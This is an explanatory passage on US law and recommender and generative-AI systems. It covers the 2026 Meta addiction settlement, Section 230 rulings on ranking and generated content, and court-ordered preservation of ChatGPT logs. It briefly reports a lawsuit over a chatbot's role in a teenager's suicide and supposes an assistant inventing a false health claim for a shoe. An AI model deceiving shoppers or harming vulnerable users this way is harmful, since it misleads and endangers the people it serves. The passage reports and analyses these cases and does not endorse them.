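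In the United States, much of the pressure on recommenders has come from lawsuits. On 26 August 2026, Meta settled claims by state attorneys general that Facebook and Instagram were addictive and harmed children. News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) reports that the money will go to 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories, though other reports count the parties differently. The agreement will also change how young users interact with both apps, according to ABC News' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026).

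The settlement money gives other platforms a strong reason to review their designs. Meta's *An Open Letter to TikTok and YouTube* (2026) invites both platforms to join it in supporting teenagers. But a settlement is not a court ruling, so it does not establish that an engaging feed is illegal or decide who is liable when the platform makes the content.

Whether courts can examine content made for one person depends partly on Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provides. The law does not protect information that the service creates or develops, even "in part". Courts have disagreed about whether it covers ranking. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), a federal appeals court held that recommending users' posts was protected. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another held that TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous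 challenge to a ten-year-old was the company's own expression, so Section 230 did not protect it.

Plaintiffs suing over addictive design try to avoid the problem by targeting features instead of posts. In 2023, the federal judge overseeing many of these cases ruled that Section 230 blocked product-defect claims about endless feeds and engagement-driven algorithms, but not claims about weak parental controls. The judge ruled that the First Amendment's protection of free speech, rather than Section 230, blocked the claim about notifications containing a platform's own content.

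An operator has the strongest case for protection under Section 230 when its system outputs the identifier of someone else's video, and a much weaker case when the system writes a sales pitch. If an assistant invents the claim that a shoe prevents knee injuries, the seller did not provide that information. If the assistant accurately repeats the seller's false claim, the operator can argue that the seller is responsible. Courts often ask whether the service materially contributed to what made the content unlawful, a test from *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008).

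The judge in *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) applied this test to advertising tools. The Australian businessman Andrew Forrest sued over scam ads that used his likeness, alleging that Meta's software had helped assemble them. The judge refused to dismiss the case under Section 230 because it was unclear whether the tools were neutral or had contributed to the ads' content. A platform that writes the script and generates the pictures, as Kuaishou's does, would find it harder to call its tools neutral. A user who prompts a clip, as on Vibes, helps create it, but the law allows more than one creator, so the platform could also count as one.

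Even without this protection, a company is liable only if the person suing proves that a legal wrong, such as deception or a defective product, caused harm. The company may argue that the content is protected speech, although misleading commercial advertising is not protected. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a chatbot and a teenager's suicide, the judge was not prepared at that early stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech and let most of the claims proceed. The parties later settled.

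Courts, unlike most researchers, can order a company to save and hand over records. In the copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and other publishers, a judge ordered OpenAI in 2025 to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The court later required it to produce 20 million of them without identifying details. A shopper could obtain an assistant's rejected drafts the same way, but would first need to suspect that something was wrong and sue before the company deleted them.
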